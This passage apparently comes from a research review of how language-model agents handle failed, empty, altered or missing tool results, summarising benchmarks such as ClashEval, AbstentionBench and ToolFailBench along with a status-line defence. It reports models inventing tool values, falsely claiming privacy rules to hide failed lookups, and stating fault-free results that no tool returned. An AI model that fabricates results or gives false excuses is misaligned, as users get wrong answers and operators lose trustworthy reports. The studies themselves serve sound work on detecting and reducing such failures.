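- A hedged response passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication presents a value without a warning. The model might invent a balance of $4,182.30 or state that the balance is "#Zx!!".

Sethi and colleagues call the second and fourth groups dishonest, and the published rates combine very different responses. An invented balance would probably mislead a customer, while "#Zx!!" would probably make the customer suspicious.

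The main analysis covers 688 of the 1,024 questions. The other 336 fall outside the tool's described purpose, so a refusal that gives this reason is accurate. The judge tended to mark such refusals as false anyway. In a validation sample, a human annotator checked ten of these verdicts and agreed with none.

The table gives the dishonest rate for each type of failure, with 86 questions per type. The neutral prompt leaves out the instruction to rely on the tool's value.

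| What the tool returned | Deployment prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error, with an error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |
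| A timeout, with an error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Under the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest. All 97 followed silent failures, in which the tool returned a success status. The model avoided both fabrication and false excuses in 419 of the 516 silent failures, or about four in five. The two highest rates of dishonesty occurred when another string appeared in place of the value, while empty results led to dishonesty only about one time in twelve.

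The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values probably overstates the share of users who would be misled. A reply that the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but many users would understand from it that the number had been withheld.

### The status line

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the same prompt. Before answering, the model had to write one line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned no usable value, and listed errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

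The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). The change fixed 92 questions and made one worse. The model, the questions and the tool results were the same as before, so the model was evidently able to recognise almost all of these failures.

The model may still not have noticed every failure the first time. The instruction makes the model assess the result before answering, gives it an acceptable alternative to answering, and lists signs of failure that closely match the types in the benchmark. With two other instructions, which required the model to verify the result but named no failure state, the rate fell only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state. The list of signs may also have contributed, because a model might not otherwise treat a redacted value as a failed lookup.

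The defence also worked in the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents, though less completely. It cut the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI (on the eight domains held back for validation), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. A program can read the status line with a simple text search. A missing status line is also a warning, because responses without one contained fabrications 46% to 49% of the time.

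The experiment doesn't show how often a model's status line would read FAILED when the tool had worked. Every tool result was a failure, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and Sethi and colleagues report no run with a working tool. They report that more than 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, but that figure describes the answer below the status line, not the line itself. If unusable results are rare, even a low false-alarm rate could make most FAILED lines wrong, as with empty replies.

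The study has other limits. The tools were stubs, simple programs that return prepared text, so the overall rate depends on the researchers' decision to use each type of failure equally often. The main results come from one model. The judge was from the same model family, and a single annotator checked it on 30 responses, where it caught all ten fabrications. Three other models, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, were tested under fewer conditions and showed the same pattern. Telling the models to verify the result reduced fabrication in all three, but the reduction was statistically significant in only two.

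### Detection compared with false alarms

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did include working tools. Six models carried out 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. In most trials, a single fault occurred partway through, and the tools then worked normally again. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared and a parameter name the tool no longer accepted. The fourth kind silently changed the result by shifting a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. These altered results were wrong rather than missing, so they are closer to the broken calculator than to the corrupted bank balance.

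A judge model read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next. Without knowing whether a fault had occurred, it decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a silently altered result, and 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within half a percentage point of each other, although the faults call for different responses.

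The last of these figures makes 58.8% less impressive, because an agent was only about 2.2 times as likely to object to an altered result as to a correct one. If one result in 50 were silently wrong, an objection from the agent would raise the probability of a fault from 2% to only about 4%. An objection is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it is still worth investigating when a check is easy.

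The measurement has its own errors. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of 92 trials, and Kraishan had to abandon a finer coding with a separate category for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it, so the 58.8% measures visible reactions, and the rate of noticing could be higher.

Kraishan measured recovery separately, by comparing the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run of the same model. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was not clearly different after a silently altered result, at 60.4%. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. The result for altered data is weak evidence of recovery, because the comparison ignores what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong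 stock price and repeats it, the environment still ends in the correct state and the trial counts as recovered.

Kraishan found that agents that visibly reacted to a fault recovered 55.6% of the time, and those that didn't recovered 55.7% of the time. This comparison combines types of fault that differ in how easy they are to notice and to recover from. Within the same type of fault, agents that reacted recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between the models.

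### Empty replies that might be true

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports a much higher fabrication rate after silent failures, 56.6%. The experiment used 12 stub tools, 30 routine business requests and four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3). Each tool returned a success status with an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a record containing only its own identifier.

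But Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the model presents it as a real finding, and after an empty list it may be a real finding. In one reply classed as a fabrication, the model wrote that there seemed to be no profile data for the account. In one classed as honest, it wrote that it had been unable to retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available. Either reply could be right, so the 56.6% doesn't mean that models invented data in more than half of the cases. The unfamiliar error code is a fairer test. The GPT models had their highest fabrication rates on it because they tended to treat it as a sign that there was no relevant data.

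Real services create the same ambiguity. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for senior staff at companies of a certain size. Searching for the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 people. Searching for "vice_president" returned none, because the vendor's vocabulary didn't include that term. Both replies had status 200, the standard web code for success, and no error field.

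Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to this kind of failure and let them call the live services for up to four turns. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. The tools and failures were real, but the researchers work at Monid, the company whose service relayed the calls, and they chose parameters whose accepted values are not fully published, so these rates don't describe commercial services in general.

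A search can also fail when it returns results. When the company size was written as "51-200", with a hyphen instead of the comma that the vendor expected, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size condition. Li and colleagues used such matches to detect ignored conditions. They ran each query without the parameter, with a valid value and with an altered value, then compared the counts and the first few records. An agent could run the search without the seniority condition as a control. If that search finds many thousands of people, it is more likely that the service didn't recognize the seniority term than that there are no vice presidents.

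Li and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't depend on the model detecting that results are missing. They listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, and the number of calls with an unrecognised term fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

### Part of the data

An incomplete result may be more dangerous than an empty one, because the model can compute an answer from it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and compared their final answers with known correct ones. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true total was 48,750.

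Truncated results of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, against 17.3% across all nine types of fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure, but 15.3% still ended in fabrication. Timeouts led to fabrication in 14.7% of runs. Sethi and colleagues, by contrast, found no dishonesty after signalled failures under their deployment prompt. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Kaynar and colleagues used multi-step tasks with another route to the answer, and they count any wrong or unsupported value as a fabrication. An agent that worked around the timeout and then made an arithmetic mistake would get the same label as one that made up a number.

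They trace the problem to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. As evidence, they report that agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is suggestive, but an agent that recognised the bad data and switched to a different tool would also not repeat the call. The type of fault mattered less than the averages suggest, explaining about 6% of the variation in fabrication between runs. The choice of model explained about 4%.

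Checks outside the model can catch some of these errors. One monitor compared the agent's claims with the tool outputs and sent the agent back to correct those that didn't match. This cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

### False refusals

A model can also withhold an answer and give the wrong reason, which leaves the user unaware that a tool failed. In Singh's experiment, this happened in 1 of 396 valid runs with a neutral system prompt, and in 15 of 380 with added instructions to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information. For example, when asked for a patient's allergies, a model replied that it couldn't access medical records because of privacy and security protocols. In fact, the tool had returned an unusable result, and neither the prompt nor the tool description prohibited looking up the record. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records.

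The label seems sound, since a human annotator who couldn't see the judge's decisions confirmed 15 of the 16 refusals. The cause of the refusals is less clear because Singh reports no runs in which the tools worked. Some models might have refused to share the medical record under the stricter prompt even if it had arrived intact. Sethi and colleagues also found few false refusals, 1 in 688 responses under their deployment prompt and 12 under the neutral one.

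Such a refusal hides the fault from the operator, because the user doesn't complain about a broken tool and anyone who reads the log sees what looks like a careful assistant. It is also weak evidence about whether the model noticed the fault. The model may have recognised that the result was empty and made an excuse, or it may have reacted to the words "medical record" and "privacy".

### Recovery from signalled and silent failures

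*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that chain together simulated tools, often with more than one valid route to the goal. One tool returns either an error message or a well-formed result that makes no sense, such as a negative stock count. The fault lasts for one call or is permanent. To recover, the model must retry after a temporary fault, take another route around a permanent one, or stop when no route is left.

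The table gives average recovery rates across the nine models with a warning in the prompt that tools might fail. The rates for silent failures are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Fault | With an error message | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

These rates don't measure detection alone, because a model that notices an impossible stock count but then chooses the wrong alternative tool counts as a failure, as does one that never noticed. Comparing the columns is still useful, because the right next step is the same in both. After a temporary fault, the model only has to call the tool again, so most of the 54-point gap in the first row presumably comes from models that didn't recognise the bad result or didn't act on it.

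The warning made a large difference for some models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a temporary silent fault from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both completed more than 70% of tasks when nothing failed and the prompt contained no warning. The standard prompt told the models to report only essential facts and leave out technical details. The version with the warning added a reason to check and permission not to finish, as the status line did. It asked the models to consider whether each result was coherent, and let them stop and explain which step had failed.

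### Over-trust, missing instructions or limited ability

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to over-trust, as do Zhu and colleagues. They argue that models treat whatever a tool returns as authoritative. This fits the calculator experiment, in which models did worse with a broken tool than with none. Instructions to trust the tool also do some harm. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, telling the model to rely on the returned value raised dishonesty from 10.17% to 14.10%, and it raised fabrication in the three other models by 6 to 17 points. But a more strongly worded version produced 12.06%, no worse than the original instruction. When the prompt asked the model to verify the result, keeping or removing the instruction to rely on the tool made little difference. Simple trust in tools also wouldn't explain why a model reported four out of five silent failures honestly.

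The evidence that missing instructions are a cause comes mainly from the status line. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Of the three prompts they tested, CrewAI's had the firmest requirement for a final answer and the highest rate of dishonesty, 24.67%.

Yet instructions don't always help. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Visible reactions to faults rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, but neither increase was distinguishable from chance. For silently altered results, the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The experiment tested only one instruction in one model family, but the contrast with the status line makes sense. A model can find a null or redacted value by reading the result,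 but to find a stock price that is 30% too high, it has to know roughly what the price should be, which an instruction to check doesn't tell it.

Limited ability explains some of the rest. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, smaller models fabricated more often. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fabricated in 25.9% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. But general competence does not by itself prevent fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of runs against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in model size adds about 18 points to success on tasks without faults but only 5 points to recovery from faults. Their estimate comes from six open models, which also differ in many ways other than size.

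The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. The reasoning models visibly reacted to faults 9.3 points less often on average. The difference was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek difference could be due to chance. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing step-by-step reasoning from their agents raised fabrication by 8.3 points.

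The two results may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues scored the final answer, while Kraishan scored what the agent wrote immediately after the fault. A reasoning model that identifies the fault while reasoning and then changes course without mentioning it would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, though neither experiment tests this directly.

Together, the experiments suggest that missing instructions are the main cause of failure when the result is visibly unusable, at least for gemini-2.5-flash. When a value is wrong but plausible, over-trust and limited ability are harder to separate, because a model that can't tell a wrong price from a right one will appear to trust the tool whether or not it does. Neither over-trust nor limited ability explains why models mistook the zero vice presidents for a fact on first reading. The reply lacked the information they needed,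 which they could have got only with another query.

An explicit error status would remove much of the problem, but only if the tool can detect that it failed. A database server can detect that a request has timed out, but *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) argues that a search tool can't determine whether its results lack the answer, so any warning that they do has to be a prediction.

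## Experiments in which search results lack the answer or have been altered

A search for the Aldermere library's opening hours may return a page on the library's history, with an address and a phone number but no hours. The call succeeds, and the text is fluent and on topic. A short program could detect an empty list or a "[REDACTED]" in a result, but to notice that this page lacks the hours, a model has to compare the question with everything on the page.

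An altered result is even harder to detect. If someone changes the hours on the library's page from 9:00–17:00 to 11:00–19:00, nothing looks missing or out of place. Even if the model remembers different hours, those may be out of date. The surprisal test doesn't help with either page because the model wrote neither.

### Pages without the answer

Early tests gave models documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, and counted how often the models declined to answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) called the ability to decline in such cases negative rejection and made it one of four parts of RGB, a benchmark in English and Chinese. All six models tested struggled with it. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still used RGB, because researchers can control how much irrelevant or false text the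 documents contain.

*FaithEval* (2024) also included contexts that contradict themselves and contexts with invented facts, for about 4,900 problems in all. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, the right response is "unknown" when the context lacks the answer and "conflict" when it is inconsistent. If the context contradicts common knowledge, the model should still follow the context. Even the best models of 2024 often failed, and larger models weren't necessarily better.

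*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a missing answer more exactly. Documents are sufficient for a question if they support a plausible answer to it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name the country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the document adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of a relevant page that is not sufficient. The question is which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The page explains at length what a 404 error is and why it occurs, but does not name the laboratory.

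Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, according to whether the documents supplied with each were sufficient to answer it, and had five models answer the questions from those documents. The first three columns of figures cover the 52 questions whose documents were insufficient, and the last column covers the other 63.

| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: withheld an answer | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: withheld an answer |
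|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 4.8% |

The models gave answers to between 27% and 50% of the questions that could not be answered from their documents. All five models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

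A withheld answer from one of these models was fairly good evidence that the documents were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withheld answers about five times as often when the documents were insufficient as when they were sufficient. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the ratio was about 30, though this is based on a single withheld answer among the 63 questions with sufficient documents. When a model did answer, that was much weaker evidence that the documents were sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 98% of the questions with sufficient documents but also half of those with insufficient ones, so an answer only halved the odds that the documents were insufficient.

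Yet when Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the labelled questions and documents and asked only whether the documents were sufficient, it was right 93% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this prompt included a worked example and told the model to break the problem into steps. But the result resembles the effect of the status line in the fault-injection experiments.

On three standard sets of questions, the larger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model had learned in training either the answer or the one fact that the documents left out. Such answers are useful, but they can hide that the search failed.

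Supplying documents also made the models more willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of the time without documents and 18.6% of the time with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this change is desirable, because many of the documents did contain the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when its documents were insufficient. The second figure excludes questions whose documents were sufficient, and the remaining questions are probably harder, so the documents may not account for the whole rise.

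### How training affects withholding

Joren and colleagues tried to train a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to decline to answer when it should. Before fine-tuning, it declined 11.8% of questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require several facts. After fine-tuning on 2,000 questions with their reference answers, it never declined. The researchers then repeated the training with "I don't know" as the answer to 400 questions whose documents were insufficient. This version declined 2.2% of questions and got 74.8% wrong, compared with 59.4% for the original model. The training was unstable, with large differences between checkpoints, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the results suggest that ordinary training on questions with answers can easily remove any tendency a model had to admit that it doesn't know.

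In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models trained to reason at length. They used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't said what the dog weighs. For mathematics and science, they took answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from.

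The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises, and often invented the deleted information. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained as often as before or less often. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

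The likely cause is training that rewards only correct answers, which encourages guessing, as it does in search agents. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But for questions with missing context, abstention fell most at an earlier stage, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those examples had missing context.

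The models may detect more than their answers show, since they often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that large reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. However, doubt in the reasoning is not a reliable sign of detection. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstention, they also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, especially with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

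A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves the models' ability to reason about uncertainty. Such a prompt may still be enough when a search result is missing, if the model already detects that the answer is absent and only needs to be told that it may leave the question unanswered. However, the experiment involved no tools, and current reasoning models may behave differently from these two.

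### Changing the answer by degrees

Documents can meet the definition of sufficient even if the answer in them is false, so a page with altered opening hours qualifies. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do with such pages. It has more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer.

They first asked the model each question without the document to get its own answer, called its prior. They then changed the answer in the document and asked again. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the true number by ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

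In the first three columns of figures, the model's prior was correct and the document was false. In the last column, the prior was wrong and the document was correct.

| Model | Kept its correct prior | Adopted the false value | Gave some other answer | Adopted the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
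| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o, which are also old models, accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. So a model can reject more false documents without also rejecting more correct ones.

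All the models accepted large changes less often than small ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It adopted the correct value of 30 when the document gave it, but it also adopted an incorrect value of 45. Both were higher than its original answer and neither was absurd, so it had little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

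The comical changes sometimes led to a correct answer. Without a document, GPT-4o named the wrong doubles partner for a tennis player at a 2007 tournament. Given a document that named the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it correctly answered Sandy Gumulya, apparently because it could recognise a name that it hadn't produced unaided.

The model also adopted the document's value less often when it was more confident in its prior. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the average probability that the model gave to the prior's tokens. Depending on the subject, a rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the adoption rate by a modest 1 to 4.5 points or so. The confidence was often misplaced. On questions about names, GPT-4o's average confidence was 85%, but only 44.5% of its priors were correct. Llama 3 was about as confident on questions about places, where 29% of its priors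 were correct.

The questions have flaws, because GPT-4o wrote them from web pages. One gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require an average speed of about 730 kilometres an hour. GPT-4o's prior answer was also 49.45 seconds, so the benchmark counts it as correct.

### Newer models under instructions to trust the tool

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. It has 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a tool. The tools are simulated and return values that Soni chose to contradict what a model would probably remember. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the price based on training data would be about $180.

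Seventeen of the models called the tool and then failed to use its value on only 0.67% to 5.48% of the questions. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, did so on 11.17% (70 billion parameters) and 30.43% (8 billion). The rates would be slightly higher as a share of only the questions on which the model called the tool, rising from 5.5% to 6.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini, for example.

These figures may reflect the finance prompt rather than a general tendency of newer models to accept nearly anything a tool returns. The prompt told models that "the tool return is ground truth" even when it contradicts what they remember, so a model that noticed the strange price and obeyed the prompt would get full marks. The prompt did allow models to add that a value seemed off, as long as they reported the value first. Soni doesn't report how often any model did so, so the results show whether models followed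 the tool but not whether they noticed anything odd.

Models did worst in finance, where the median model ignored the tool's value in 12.24% of cases, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and market values they remember instead of the tool's numbers. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because both figures rely on a program that looks for the expected value in the answer and can miss a faithful paraphrase. The program and the two models that also judged the answers agreed least often in finance.

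Soni also can't confirm that a model which ignored the tool was relying on memory, because Soni assumed a plausible prior rather than recording each model's own. Wu and colleagues did record it.

A model that adopts a value it has reason to doubt fails in ClashEval but passes in ToolFailBench. FaithEval also counts repeating an invented fact from the context as correct. A high score on any of the three might therefore reflect a fixed habit of trusting or distrusting results rather than an ability to tell good results from bad ones.

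### The cost of rejecting surprises

A model that rejected every search result contradicting its prior answer would avoid most planted falsehoods, but it would also reject true results whenever its prior answer was wrong. ClashEval includes 238 news questions based on articles from March 2024. GPT-4o answered 21 of them (8.8%) correctly without the articles and 231 (97.1%) with the true articles. If it had rejected every article that disagreed with its prior answer, it would have stayed at 21.

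Suppose that someone alters 12 of the 238 articles, about 5%. A model that always follows the article gets those 12 wrong and still answers about 219 correctly. A model that rejects every article that contradicts its prior answer avoids the 12 false values, but it also rejects about 206 true articles, because its prior answers match only 20 of the 226 unaltered ones. Rejecting the false values gains it only about one correct answer, since its prior answer is right for about one of the altered articles.

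The rule gives more correct answers only if enough of the articles are false:

share of false articles > 1 − (accuracy without documents / accuracy with true documents)

For news, this break-even rate of false documents is 1 − 8.8/97.1, or about 91%. For drug doses, which GPT-4o answered correctly 57.8% of the time from memory and 86.3% with the true document, it is about 33%. Memory is therefore a much better check on facts that rarely change. It is least useful for news, which reports what has changed since training, and a model that rejected results for contradicting its memory would also reject the current date. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a hospital might reasonably reject surprising doses even when false documents are less common than 33%.

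The size of the difference between a search result and what the model remembers doesn't reliably show whether the result is wrong. A daily dose ten times the remembered one is probably an error, but a share price can fall by 90% after a fraud comes to light.

Wu and colleagues tried a less drastic rule based on the model's own probabilities. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after putting the probabilities on a common scale, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. The document was false in half of the scored cases and true in the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all cases in which it replaced its own correct answer with a false one from the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

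If only 2% of real search results were false, the same rule would cause more errors than it prevented. It prevents an error in about 39% of cases where the document is false and causes one in about 13% of cases where the document is true. In 1,000 searches where either the model's prior answer or the document is right, but not both, 20 would have a false document, and the rule would prevent about 8 errors and cause about 125.

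When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, Claude Opus adopted false values less often (23.7% of cases instead of 28.7%), but it also adopted correct values less often (77.8% instead of 90.1%). *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related conflict, in which making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

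Much of the trade-off comes from requiring the model to give a single answer. If a model remembers that the Aldermere library opens at nine but finds eleven in the search results, it can answer eleven, cite the source and mention that it remembered nine. The user then has the correct time if the hours have changed, and a reason to call the library if they haven't.

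## Tests in which no tool ran

If no tool ran, a model has no returned text to judge, as it would if it received a cookie notice or a wrong share price. It has to notice that a call has no result after it, or that the task needs a tool that isn't in its tool list. In experiments, some models report nearly every missing tool and others report none, even though these cases should be easy because they require no knowledge of facts such as share prices or opening hours. The harness and the instructions affect the results as much as the model does.

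### A call and an answer in one reply

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, by the independent researcher Bhaskar Gurram, tested 13 models on tasks with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Some answers reported a tool's result although no tool had returned anything. This happened in 42.5% of runs with Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B and in none with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B.

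The harness caused much of this. It used the ReAct format, in which a tool call goes on a line starting "Action:" and the answer on a line starting "Final Answer:", and it set no stop sequence.

1. The model writes "Action:" and a correct call to the weather tool.
2. Nothing halts generation at the end of the call, so the model carries on and writes "Final Answer: It is 31°C and humid in Mumbai."
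3. The parser, the part of the harness that searches the model's text for calls and answers, looks for a final answer first.
4. It finds one and ends the episode. The call stands a line above, but the harness never runs it.
5. The user receives a temperature that the model made up.

The harness recognised no tool call in 469 runs from the nine commercial models. In 462 of those runs, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same reply.

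Stopping the model at the word "Observation", as is usual, would not have prevented this, because a model that goes straight from its call to its answer never writes that word. Gurram suggests stopping the model at the end of the call instead, or having the parser reject any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run.

He also suggests native function calling, in which the model uses the call format its developer trained it on and the harness receives the call separately from the answer. In the original harness, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs and fabricated results in 17% of runs by one count and 26% by another. With native function calling, it called a tool in 93.5% of runs, so it could have answered without calling one in only 6.5%.

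### Carrying on and making things up

For the first count, fixed rules marked a run as fabricated if no tool output had arrived and the answer still claimed a tool's result or action. The rules excluded empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of what the model intended to do. For the second count, GPT-4.1-mini labelled the runs that had no tool call. It gave the same label to 96.4% of the runs that the rules had marked as fabricated, but it also marked many others, so the first count is best read as a minimum. Gurram has not yet checked either count against human labels.

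The table shows eight of the 13 models. The last column counts what the judge considered fabrications in the runs where the model made no call.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated (rules) | Fabricated (judge) | Fabricated when there was no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 131 of 190 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% | 46 of 81 |
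| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 52 of 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | no such runs |

The overall rate depends on how often a model continued without a result and how often it then invented one. The last column helps to separate the two. GPT-4.1-mini usually stopped after its call, but when it didn't, it nearly always invented a result. GPT-4o-mini went without a call in 120 of its 200 runs and invented a result in only 29 of them. It had a slightly higher overall rate than GPT-4.1-mini but was far less likely to invent a result when it had none.

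GPT-4o's zero is weak evidence about whether it can detect a missing result, because it made a call in all 50 of its runs and never had to answer without one. Hermes has the highest rate by the rules, but there is less evidence for that rate because only the final answers and step counts survive from the open models' runs.

In this harness, the model wrote the call and the answer in one go, and the answer gave its prediction of what the tool would return. An invented answer therefore also doesn't prove that the model checked for a result and failed to notice there was none. Still, the text it was continuing contained no result, and some models' output reflected that, or at least didn't contradict it.

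The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. Gurram had four OpenAI models do 80 other tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including a web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The two versions had different outcomes in 33 cases, and in 23 of these the model had already made a different choice about whether to call a tool.

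### Why such answers pass for good ones

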